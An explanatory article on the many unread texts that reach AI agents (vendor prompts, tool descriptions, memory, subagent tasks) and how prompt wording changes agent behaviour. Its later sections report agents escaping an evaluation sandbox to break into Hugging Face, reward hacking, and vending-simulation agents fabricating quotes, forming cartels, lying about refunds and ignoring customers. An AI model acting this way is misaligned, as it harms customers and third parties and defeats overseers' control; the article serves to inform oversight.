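# Unread instructions in AI agent pipelines, and how prompts are reviewed, tested and versioned

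## What instructions does an AI agent receive, and who writes them?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web search or a payment service. People direct agents mostly in ordinary prose, and any text the model receives can affect what the agent does. A company that wants an agent to answer its customers writes down how the agent should behave, and software passes that text to the model along with whatever the customer types. The model also receives text written by the vendor that built the agent, the makers of its tools, colleagues who once edited a shared file, and the model itself in earlier sessions.

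The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its standing instructions, such as a shop with a customer-service agent or a laboratory that sets up an agent for an evaluation. A programmer who runs a coding agent on her own machine is both operator and user. Model providers use different names for the role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls the operator the "developer" and uses "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority among the parties fundamentally unchanged.

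### One text per call

A language model takes in a sequence of text and generates a continuation. It retains nothing from one call to the next, so each call has to contain everything the task requires. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and feeds back the results. The assembled prompt is the complete text that the model receives in one call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness adds the request to the standing text and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the previous prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns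 a message for the user instead of a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex resends the whole conversation at every step. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on that text. A sentence added at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the harness has shortened the conversation in between. Because new text can enter at any step, an operator who inspected only the initial prompt has not seen the full prompt the model later acts on.

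Codex, the program on the user's machine, sends its material to OpenAI's servers as separate fields, and the servers set the order of those fields in the prompt. According to Bolin, the system message comes first, followed by the tools, the instructions and the conversation. The servers also control the content of the system message, while Codex supplies the rest.

### Where the text comes from

In an invented example, a small kitchenware shop uses an agent to answer customers who want refunds. The shop rents the agent from a software vendor and connects it to a refund tool from its payment supplier. Nine kinds of text can reach the model.

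The vendor's built-in prompt usually comes first. It covers general conduct, answer format and tool use, and the vendor can rewrite it with any update. Operators can see more of it in some cases than in others. Codex's instructions for each model are in a public code repository, and a setting lets the operator substitute a different file. OpenAI's servers may also add a system message, and OpenAI says developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of such messages. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, says of the built-in prompt, "You never see it", meaning that it does not appear in the user's terminal. However, Mason (2026) extracted Claude Code's prompt from the published software package for *Arbiter*, a study of contradictions in such prompts.

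These texts are long. The prompts Mason collected from three coding agents in early 2026 ran to 1,490 lines for Claude Code, 298 for Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. The Claude Code prompt had about 78,000 characters, or roughly 13,000 English words. That count included the descriptions of more than fifteen tools, most of which a later version moved into a separate field. Mason also recorded 49 Claude Code sessions over five days in March 2026. Within one version, only the section on the working environment (the current folder, the date, the state of the code) differed between sessions. A new version could change the prompt much more. Between two releases, Anthropic added a section on memory that made up a quarter of the new prompt.

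The operator's own system prompt comes next. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, and the user usually does not see it. In many products, the model receives both the vendor's built-in system prompt and the operator's. The kitchenware shop's system prompt allows refunds of up to $50 without approval and sends anything larger to a member of staff. The shop can read and change this text at any time. In Codex, the equivalent is an entry in a settings file, which the harness passes on with the role "developer". A role indicates how much weight a message should carry, but it does not reliably show who wrote the message. For example, the harness also gives the "developer" role to a message about file permissions that it builds from text bundled with the program.

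A tool description states what a tool does and when to use it, and the tool's maker normally writes it. The shop's payment supplier, for example, wrote in its refund tool's description that the agent should refund any dissatisfied customer. The shop can disconnect the tool, but the supplier controls the wording. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a separate program, the MCP server, supplies the tools and their descriptions. Bolin notes that the server can change its list of tools during a session. Errors in tool descriptions are easy to miss. Bolin's own sample listing includes a weather tool whose name refers to a forecast and whose inputs are latitude and longitude, but whose description reads "Get weather alerts for a US state".

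According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default lists only the names of MCP tools in its opening prompt and loads a tool's full description when a task calls for it. This saves space, but an operator who reads only the opening prompt will not see any instructions in those descriptions.

Context files contain instructions that the harness loads into the prompt. A project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md typically holds conventions, commands and notes on how the code fits together, and anyone with permission to edit the project can change it. The files are ordinary text on disk, so they are easy to read, but the operator may have to work out which ones apply. Claude Code loads certain rules only when the model opens a file of a matching type, and the terminal then shows a one-line notice with the rule file's name but not its content. According to Anthropic, the /context command lists which CLAUDE.md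 and memory files the harness has loaded. Codex gathers its equivalent from several places, puts the more specific instructions later and sends the result with the label "user", although the user may have typed none of it.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for one kind of task. Its author is whoever published it, which may be the operator, a colleague or a stranger. Claude Code puts a one-line description of each available skill into the opening prompt and adds the full text only when the skill is used. The kitchenware shop has installed a skill that explains how to draft an apology e-mail.

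Memory is text that the agent wrote itself. Claude Code keeps a file of what Anthropic calls "notes to itself from previous sessions", such as commands that worked and mistakes to avoid, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes into each new session. The user can open and edit the file, but its content does not appear in the terminal. The shop's agent keeps a similar file on how past customers reacted. Compaction produces a related kind of text. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute. In Claude Code the substitute is a summary, and in Codex it includes an encrypted item that the operator cannot read and that Bolin calls "opaque".

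The user also writes a request, which they can see in full. It is often the smallest part of the prompt. In Anthropic's illustration of a typical session, the request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The material already in place totals 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the built-in prompt and 1,800 for the project's context file. The rest is memory, the user's general preferences, skill descriptions, tool names and details of the machine. By these figures, which Anthropic chose as representative and did not measure across real users, the request makes up about 0.6% of the first prompt.

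An agent receives tool results once it starts working. A program generates them, but the words inside may come from anyone, since a result can be a web page, a customer's e-mail or a colleague's file. OpenAI gives such text no authority by default, so the model should treat any command in it as information. Claude Code's terminal shows that the agent has read a file but not what the file contained. In Anthropic's illustration, the first file adds 2,400 tokens, more than fifty times the length of the request that led to it.

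Finally, a delegated prompt is one that a model writes for another model while a task is running. In Claude Code, the main model can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second run of a model with a separate context window. The subagent receives its own built-in prompt, usually the project's context file, and, in place of a user's request, a task written by the main model. That task is 120 tokens long in Anthropic's illustration. None of this text appears in the terminal. The subagent doesn't receive the earlier conversation, so a limit the user set there reaches it only if the main model included it in the delegated prompt.

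### The refund agent's prompt

A customer writes to the kitchenware shop to ask for a refund on her $80 kettle because it is too loud. The agent looks up the order, and the harness builds the prompt for the second call. The texts and token counts in the table are invented.

| Part, in the order the model receives it | Writer | Tokens (approx.) | Shop's own text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in prompt: tone, safety, how to call tools | Agent vendor | 3,000 | No |
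| Tool descriptions, among them "Refund any dissatisfied customer" | Payment supplier, agent vendor | 900 | No |
| System prompt: "Refund up to $50 without approval. Above that, ask a member of staff" | Shop | 400 | **Yes** |
| Context file: returns policy and delivery times | Shop | 600 | **Yes** |
| Skill description: drafting an apology e-mail | Publisher of the skill | 50 | No |
| Memory file: "Customers who mention bad reviews calm down after a full refund" | The agent, in earlier sessions | 350 | No |
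| Request: the kettle is too loud, money back please | Customer | 60 | No |
| Tool result: order record, one kettle, $80, delivered nine days ago | Order system | 240 | No |

The shop wrote a little under a fifth of the text (1,000 of 5,600 tokens). It requires a member of staff to approve the $80 refund, but the supplier wrote that a refund should be given, and the agent's old note is closer to the supplier's position. The harness joined these passages without comparing them. If the agent passes the case to a subagent with the words "customer unhappy with kettle, please process the refund", the subagent's instructions may not include the $50 limit.

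An unread instruction is text that the harness sends to the model but that the operator has not read in that form. Suppose the shop's owner wrote the system prompt and the returns policy, and read the supplier's sales page and the vendor's manual before signing up. The other six of the eight parts are still unread. She knows roughly what the refund tool does, but she has never seen the sentence about dissatisfied customers.

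Some prompts do not exist as a document until the program runs. Gemini CLI assembles its built-in prompt from separate functions, with switches that decide which sections to include. The source files don't show the assembled prompt, so Mason had to write a program that joined the pieces with every switch turned on. The resulting 245 lines are the largest version of the prompt, which a given user may never receive.

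An instruction can be unread without being secret or harmful. Codex's bundled instructions, for example, are public, but they are unread for every operator who has not opened them. The term also covers the customer's message and the order record, which no shop could read in advance. But the vendor's prompt, the tool description and the memory file existed before this customer wrote, so the owner could have read them with enough effort.

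## How do instructions end up unread by the operator?

The owner of the kitchenware shop acquired the sentence about dissatisfied customers when she connected a refund tool, without ever choosing to ignore it. Operators also acquire unread text when they adopt a framework, install a skill, accept an update, let a model draft a prompt, or split a prompt into parts that a program joins later.

### Prompts inherited from a framework or provider

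By early 2024, several frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for building programs on language models, wrote or rewrote prompts on the developer's behalf. One, DSPy, advertised that prompts would "fade into the background". In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) objected that he often had trouble retrieving the text these tools finally sent. He got around this with a proxy, a program that sits between a computer and the internet and can log every request to the model provider.

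One library Husain examined, Guardrails, makes a model's answers fit a fixed structure. The prompt in its sample program was a 13-word question about what kind of pet to get and what to name it, plus a placeholder that Guardrails replaced with about a hundred words of formatting instructions and some examples. When the model's answer came back cut off, the library sent another prompt requesting a repair. An experimental feature of LangChain, a popular framework, used four calls to solve a simple puzzle about two water jugs. One of its built-in prompts, which instructed the model to list the flaws in two draft answers, contained the misspelling "Let'w work this out". The error made Husain doubt that anyone had tested the prompt. By contrast, LangChain's core library generally left prompts visible, and the basic function of another library, Instructor, added only a description of the data the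 developer wanted.

A proxy on the operator's machine can't show text that a provider adds on its own servers. Willison (2025) found signs of such text in OpenAI's GPT-5. He sent the model the words "current date" through the API, and it returned "2025-08-15". A model can't know today's date from its training, so something in the prompt must have supplied it. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French and got the date in French, so his system prompt had evidently not replaced the hidden one. Willison could tell from these tests that the hidden text included a date, but not what else it contained.

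### Fragments joined at run time

Developers often store a prompt as a template with gaps that the program fills when it runs. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in code repositories, reproduces one with gaps for column names, a user's query and search results. Anyone reading the source code sees the sentences around the gaps but not the text that will fill them.

Even the person who built a program can take a long time to find out what the model receives. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 as they changed prompts in their own projects, and surveyed 50. One of the eight, who was building a coding agent and wanted to shorten its input, spent more than 55 minutes of the session working through the code that created the prompt and processed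 the material for it. Two participants had their programs print the finished prompt so they could read it, and one used a commercial tool that displays an agent's inputs. Liang and colleagues also checked 72 prompt development tools and found none that showed which code a given part of a prompt depends on.

When several people work on a product, each may read only their own part of the prompt. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers. One warned that two changes that do well separately "could merge and become a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". She hurried to submit her changes before her colleagues submitted theirs, so that someone else would have to reconcile them.

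### Text that changes after the operator has read it

A vendor can replace a prompt that an operator has already read. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's built-in prompt on 16 April 2026, alongside the release of Opus 4.7. The limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Until then, an operator's agent could have been running on new instructions even though she had changed none of her own files. A Hacker News commenter asked Anthropic to at least tell users when the system prompt had changed. A Reddit user later reported that the limit was still in the prompt after the announced withdrawal, but this is one person's account, and checking it would require the prompt text from the version the user had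 installed.

An operator's own files change too, mostly by growing. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 context files from 1,925 public code repositories. Depending on the coding tool, between 59% and 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of edits). The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions stayed below 15 words for all three tools studied. Of 100 later commits the researchers sampled and read by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones, and only 19 removed any.

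The median Claude Code file had 485 words. Eight or nine additions of median size would roughly double that if nobody deleted anything. Changes to Claude Code and Codex files typically came about a day apart, so on an active project a careful reading soon goes out of date. People may reread the whole file before adding a line, but the commit history doesn't record whether they did. If an agent has permission to edit its own context file, the file can also grow without any person editing it.

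Vendors' prompts grow the same way. Mason concluded that Claude Code's prompt "grew by accretion", with separately developed subsystems combined into one text. An employee who knows one subsystem well may never have read the rest.

### Text written by a model

Some developers ask a model to suggest or generate parts of a prompt, as two of the 20 people in the 2024 interviews by Liang and colleagues had done. A coding agent can also draft a project's entire context file, although Mason cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which model-generated files lowered agents' performance. The developer can still read a draft before using it, but the model's explanation of it may not help much. In a later post, Husain described an evaluator (a program that scores an agent's output) that Claude had written for him. It combined too many checks, and he found Claude's description of it confusing.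 He wanted to see the code or the prompt itself, and concluded that it "always pays to read the prompt".

An automatic prompt optimiser writes prompts without a person drafting or approving each version. The developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a scoring rule, and the optimiser searches for wording that scores higher. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats four steps:

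1. Run: GEPA takes a prompt from the pool, tries it on a small batch of tasks, and records the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers.
2. Critique: The scoring program returns a number for the result along with written feedback, such as an error message or a list of unmet criteria. A language model reads the prompt, the record and the feedback, and judges which instructions helped or hurt.
3. Rewrite: The same model proposes a revised prompt.
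4. Select: GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the score has improved, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a separate set of tasks.

To choose which prompt to revise, GEPA finds the prompts that score highest on each task and drops any that another prompt outperforms overall. It picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. If it always revised the prompt with the highest average score, it could get stuck improving one approach while a better one went untried. When the budget for runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

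In one example, the starting prompt was a one-line instruction to write a search query based on a question and a summary. GEPA turned it into a long document with sections on purpose, lessons learned, strategy and output, including a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011.

None of the four steps requires a person to read the prompt. GEPA selects prompts by score, so a harmful instruction can remain if the scoring rule doesn't measure the harm. The finished prompt is in ordinary English, so the developer can read it, but has good reason to use it unchanged because GEPA performs well. Across six tasks, it outperformed by an average of 6% a method that retrains the model, with as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs.

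Operators have even less chance to read delegated prompts, because the subagent acts on them at once. InfoQ reports user complaints that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than expected, and that only the detailed logs showed it. These users were worried about the choice of model, but an operator who doesn't notice that a subagent has taken over part of the job also has no reason to look for its instructions. One user added that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive work but can stay hidden in an automated pipeline "until 3 tasks downstream".

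### How often do operators read their prompts?

No published study appears to measure this directly. The closest figures come from the survey by Liang and colleagues, in which 49% of developers said they always or often needed to understand the content of a version of their prompt, and 21% said rarely or never. More developers, 63%, always or often read the prompt to find the cause of a fault, while 10% rarely or never did.

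These answers concern prompts in the developers' own software, which many of them had written themselves. They provide little evidence about whether anyone reads a vendor's built-in prompt or a supplier's tool description. The sample was also small and may not be typical. The researchers sent 1,231 invitations, also recruited through their own contacts, and got 42 usable responses. They then added the responses of the eight developers they had watched.

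The 2024 interviews suggest that even developers who write prompts may not read them closely, because they judge prompts by their output. All 20 developers learned how a model would respond by running the prompt and looking at the results, either case by case or as overall scores. Liang and colleagues describe the work as "rapid and unsystematic". Several developers had trouble recalling earlier versions, and two confused versions that differed only slightly. In the later study by Liang and colleagues, one developer worried about running the wrong prompt and asked, "Am I using what we agreed upon?"

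Other research covers related topics but doesn't show whether operators read instructions before an agent uses them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked 109 users what they thought of example system prompts and how much disclosure and control they wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about delegating tasks to coding agents, monitoring them, reviewing their work and managing risk. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) lists earlier studies of context files' content, configuration, security defects and changes over time.

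In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much reasoning the model does in Claude Code from high to medium. InfoQ reports that most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. This evidence is indirect, and some users may have noticed the change and accepted it. Still, if most people leave a visible setting alone, it seems unlikely that many go looking for a prompt that the product doesn't display.

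### What reading costs

The table shows roughly how long one reading takes at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for English prose. The prompt lengths are those Mason recorded in early 2026, converted to words at six characters per word, and the file lengths are medians from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues.

| Text | Approximate length | One reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code built-in prompt | 78,000 characters, 13,000 words | 54 minutes |
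| Gemini CLI built-in prompt, all sections on | 27,000 characters, 4,500 words | 19 minutes |
| Codex CLI built-in prompt | 22,000 characters, 3,700 words | 15 minutes |
| Median context file for GitHub Copilot | 535 words | 2 minutes |
| Median context file for Claude Code | 485 words | 2 minutes |
| Median context file for Codex | 336 words | 1½ minutes |

Instructions may take longer to read than ordinary prose. A standard readability formula, based on word and sentence length, rated the typical context file as "difficult" or "fairly difficult", but the formula is a poor guide here. Its scores only weakly matched a researcher's judgements of 100 files by eye, and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues think the low readability scores partly reflect technical vocabulary that experienced developers already know.

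Checking a prompt for contradictions takes much longer than reading it, because the reader has to compare passages that may be far apart. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks, which make 1,540 pairs. Comparing every pair at ten seconds each would take more than four hours, although a reader could skip the many pairs on unrelated subjects.

Updates add to the reading time. An operator who reread the whole Claude Code prompt once a week would spend about 47 hours a year doing so. Reading only the changes would be far quicker, but she would need a saved copy of the previous version to compare with the new one.

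### Is it worth the time?

An operator has sensible reasons not to read everything. She often can't change the vendor's prompt, and if every customer read it, thousands of them would be repeating the same work. The vendor also has its own staff to write and test it. Reading a prompt is an unreliable way to predict what a model will do. One developer in the 2024 interviews had never been confident of such predictions, and Liang and colleagues concluded that reading alone is not enough to understand how a prompt behaves. The kitchenware shop might learn more from an hour testing fifty realistic refund requests than from an hour reading the vendor's prompt.

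An operator who relies on trust and testing can still miss problems. Anthropic tested its length limit internally for weeks and found no loss of quality, but broader tests after the complaints showed a 3% drop. Operators also tend to test for problems they have already thought of. The shop might test refunds of many sizes but never try a customer who says she is dissatisfied. The owner would learn of that case by reading the supplier's one-sentence tool description.

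Reading the prompt can also save work. Husain argues that a developer who sees the final prompt can decide whether the framework is necessary, copy the prompt and drop the framework, write something shorter, or cut needless calls. In September 2025, Willison argued to vendors that hiding their system prompts and tool descriptions withholds the most useful documentation from their most sophisticated users. If he is right, some of the time an operator spends reading a prompt replaces time they would otherwise spend on manuals and trial and error.

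The objection that reading takes too long is strong for a 13,000-word prompt that changes with each release, but much weaker for short texts that directly affect what the agent is allowed to do. The shop's tool descriptions, skill description and memory file total 1,300 tokens, or about four minutes of reading, and they contain both sentences that support refunding the $80 kettle.

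## How much can prompt text change what an agent does?

The owner of the kitchenware shop could find the sentence "Refund any dissatisfied customer" in a few minutes and still not know whether it affects what the agent does. She could find out with an ablation, which means removing one part of a prompt and measuring what changes. She might collect 100 realistic requests for refunds above $50 and run the agent on each one twice, once with the sentence in the tool description and once without it, keeping the model, the tools, the order records and the rest of the prompt the same. If the agent pays without asking staff in 12 cases with the sentence and 3 without it, she can estimate that the sentence raises the rate of unapproved refunds by nine percentage points.

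A model may handle the same request differently each time, so the counts would probably differ a little even if the sentence had no effect. Using more requests, or running each one several times, makes the estimate more reliable. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the text had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher value doesn't prove the text has no effect, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect.

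The owner also has to decide what to measure. Success is whether the agent completes the task. Resource use is how much money, time or how many steps it takes. Conduct is what the agent does along the way, including anything the operator has forbidden. A prompt change can affect one of these without affecting the others. An agent that refunded everyone would close cases quickly and please customers, but it would ignore the shop's $50 limit.

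### Success and cost: context files for coding agents

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help coding agents fix bugs and add features. They used SWE-bench Lite, an established set of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a context file written by its developers. They also built a second set, CTXBENCH, from 12 less well-known Python projects that did have such files, selecting 138 tasks from 5,694 past changes. A model wrote a detailed description of each task and tests for the solution, and the researchers checked both by hand.

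Four agents attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each worked without a context file and with a model-generated one, created using the vendor's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, each agent also worked with the developers' context files, which averaged 641 words. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed all the tests.

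| Context file, compared with none | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value for success | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated by a model | CTXBENCH | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | CTXBENCH | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. Generated files lowered average success, as Mason noted, but the drop was small enough that chance could easily explain it. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), and they raised the success rate of every agent except Claude Code.

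The increase in cost was clearer. On CTXBENCH, Claude Code's average cost per task rose from $1.15 without a file to $1.33 with a generated file and $1.30 with the developers' file. For Codex with GPT-5.2, it rose from $0.38 to $0.57 and $0.54, respectively.

Gloaguen and colleagues traced the extra cost to agents following the files' instructions. With a context file, agents ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. When a file mentioned uv, a program that installs Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Part of that gap may reflect which projects rely on uv, but agents also used uv more with a context file than without one on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning text with a context file.

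Context files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took to reach the code it needed to change, although 8 of the 12 developer-written files had the project overview that vendors recommend to help agents find their way around. GPT-5.1 mini took longer to get there because it wasted steps searching for the context file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, when the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

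The context files therefore had a large effect on the agents' behavior, a moderate effect on cost, and no detectable effect on success. An operator who checked only whether the finished code passed its tests would miss most of these changes.

Context files written by stronger models raised the success rates of GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but lowered them by 3% on CTXBENCH. Removing particular kinds of instruction from the generated files made no difference. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write context files themselves, include only requirements that the project's README doesn't already cover, and test the result.

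The experiment may understate how useful context files are. Each agent attempted each task only once, and all the projects used Python, which models handle well. The detailed task descriptions may also have supplied information that an agent would normally need from the context file. The researchers did not measure whether the files made the code more secure or efficient.

Other research on time and token use is mixed. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which Codex agents used less time and fewer tokens when given context files. Khatri objects that the study did not control for how the text reached the model. In his own experiment, he removes the project's AGENTS.md in every condition so that the agent sees only what he supplies, such as the full file in one condition and a hint about where to look things up in another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*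 (2026), a guide to running such systems, lists the experiments by Khatri and by Gloaguen and colleagues as "null or conflicting" results on the value of context files.

### Conduct: OpenAI's production and research prompts

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes the largest reported effect of prompt text on an agent's conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did not have OpenAI's product system prompts during the evaluation.

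After the incident, OpenAI created an eval that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI compared the kind of "lightweight, generic" system prompt it gives to research models under evaluation with the Codex harness and system prompt, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the Codex set-up, the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lightweight prompts.

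OpenAI gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so its practical importance is hard to judge. If models with the research prompt attacked out-of-scope systems in 200 of every 1,000 runs, the Codex set-up would cut that to fewer than 2. If they did so in 5 of every 1,000 runs, it would cut that to fewer than 1 in 20,000. OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" drop this far, which leaves open how often it does. The company was testing its own product, and no outside group appears to have repeated the comparison.

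The experiment changed both the system prompt and the harness, so it does not isolate the effect of the prompt. A harness controls which tools the model has, which actions need permission and how long it can keep working. In the same report, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe the limits of their test environment the longer they worked, and it had given some of them far more room to reason than its products allow. A harness that stopped the agent sooner could prevent some attacks regardless of the system prompt. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test both prompts in both harnesses.

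The report is also unclear about which product OpenAI tested. One passage describes a drop of "over 100x" with the ChatGPT harness and system prompt, and a later passage credits the Codex harness and system prompt with a drop to under 1%. The passages may describe two experiments with similar results or the same experiment. CyberScoop, a security news site, quoted only the ChatGPT passage.

Even with these doubts, a hundredfold difference would mean that the set-up around a model can greatly affect its safety. This matters to an operator who connects to a model directly and writes her own short system prompt. She may have read that the model behaves well in a vendor's product, but her agent won't necessarily have the instructions or permission checks that contributed to that behaviour.

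### Adding one instruction

Tests that add a single instruction give a better idea of the wording's own effect. Anthropic measured how often its models engaged in reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing it as intended. On programming tasks, a model might do this by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, Opus 4.6 reward hacked in 45% of cases with no special instruction and 37.5% with a prompt telling it not to. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the rate fell from 37.5% to 20%.

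The instruction reduced reward hacking by about a sixth in Opus 4.6 and nearly half in Mythos Preview, but neither model obeyed it reliably. An operator therefore can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will work equally well on the next. The figures may also rest on few attempts. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit as few as 40 attempts per condition. If there were only 40, Opus 4.6 reward hacked in just three fewer attempts with the instruction than without it.

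In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which concerns AI systems that manage other AI systems, a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). The article does not give the size of the reduction.

The instructions in both examples were meant to improve how an agent behaves. Instructions written for other reasons can have side effects, as when Anthropic's word limit affected the quality of Claude Code's work.

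### A goal line and its side effects

Operators often give an agent a goal and let it choose the means. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, does this in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The system prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest, and that the main score is an average over five runs.

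Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 had made up quotes when it told one supplier that other distributors were offering crisps for $0.50 to $0.80 a packet, according to the business magazine Inc. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models also formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

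The prompt did not ask for any of this, but it set a goal that dishonesty could help achieve and put no limits on how to achieve it. In one run of a July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund e-mails would save money and carried no clear penalty. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. A shop that told its refund agent to keep costs as low as possible would give it a similar reason to ignore the owner of the noisy kettle.

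However, these results don't show how much of the misconduct the goal line caused. Measuring that would require runs with a different goal, or with the same goal plus an instruction to deal honestly, but Andon Labs' published comparisons are between models. They show that the choice of model matters too. Andon Labs found no lying about refunds or use of supply leverage in Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices, but less often. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than earlier Opus models, partly because it fell for scams and often left the machine mostly empty. Misconduct returned in the next model, Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

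In the competitive version, the system prompt also includes a threat to shut down agents that perform poorly, according to *Andon Labs*, an outside summary of the company's tests. In the Opus 5 test, an agent could report misconduct to the simulated management, but it always received the same automatic reply and nothing happened. The goal, the threat and the lack of consequences may all have contributed to what the agents did.

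### Moving the same information

The position of text can matter as well as its wording. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models information about the user, such as their religion, ethnicity or health. They put it in the system prompt in some runs, in the user's message in others, and left it out of the rest. Most of the 50 descriptions came from categories of personal data that European law specially protects.

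The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, the model described a demographic group, and the researchers measured how positive or negative the language was. For example, when they told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was speaking to a Christian and asked it to describe a heterosexual person, its description changed depending on where they put the word "Christian". In the second, models ranked people for help or resources in 40 scenarios, and the researchers compared each ranking with the one the model gave without any information about its audience.

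All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the ranking experiment, the system prompt could also move results further from the baseline than the user's message did, but Neumann and colleagues state this finding less firmly.

This matters to operators because the harness may determine where a fact goes, rather than the person who supplied it. Suppose a customer mentions in a chat that she is disabled, and the shop's agent saves this to its memory file. If the harness later loads that file as part of the standing instructions, the fact would move from a user's message to a position where it may have more influence. Neither the customer nor the shop would see the move. For this reason, Neumann and colleagues argue that anyone auditing an AI system should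 examine its system prompts.

The study's experiments are a weak guide to current agents. Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old, and the models produced descriptions and rankings without using tools or working through a task in steps. A bias in how a model ranks people could change which customers get a refund, but the study didn't test such decisions.

### Ordinary deployments

Most of the evidence on conduct comes from situations that few operators would create. OpenAI switched off some of its safeguards for the cybersecurity evaluation to measure what the models could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, which gave agents a reason to look for another way to succeed. A customer service agent rarely has the tools or the incentive to attack another company's servers. If it already almost never behaves this way, a better system prompt can't reduce the rate by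 much in absolute terms.

The vending machine tests are closer to normal business, but no real customers lost money. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, and suggests that a model can justify bad conduct more easily if it thinks nobody will be hurt. A model might therefore behave better in a real shop. It might also behave worse, because some models avoided misconduct only when they expected a penalty in the simulation, and a busy shop may not notice a missing refund.

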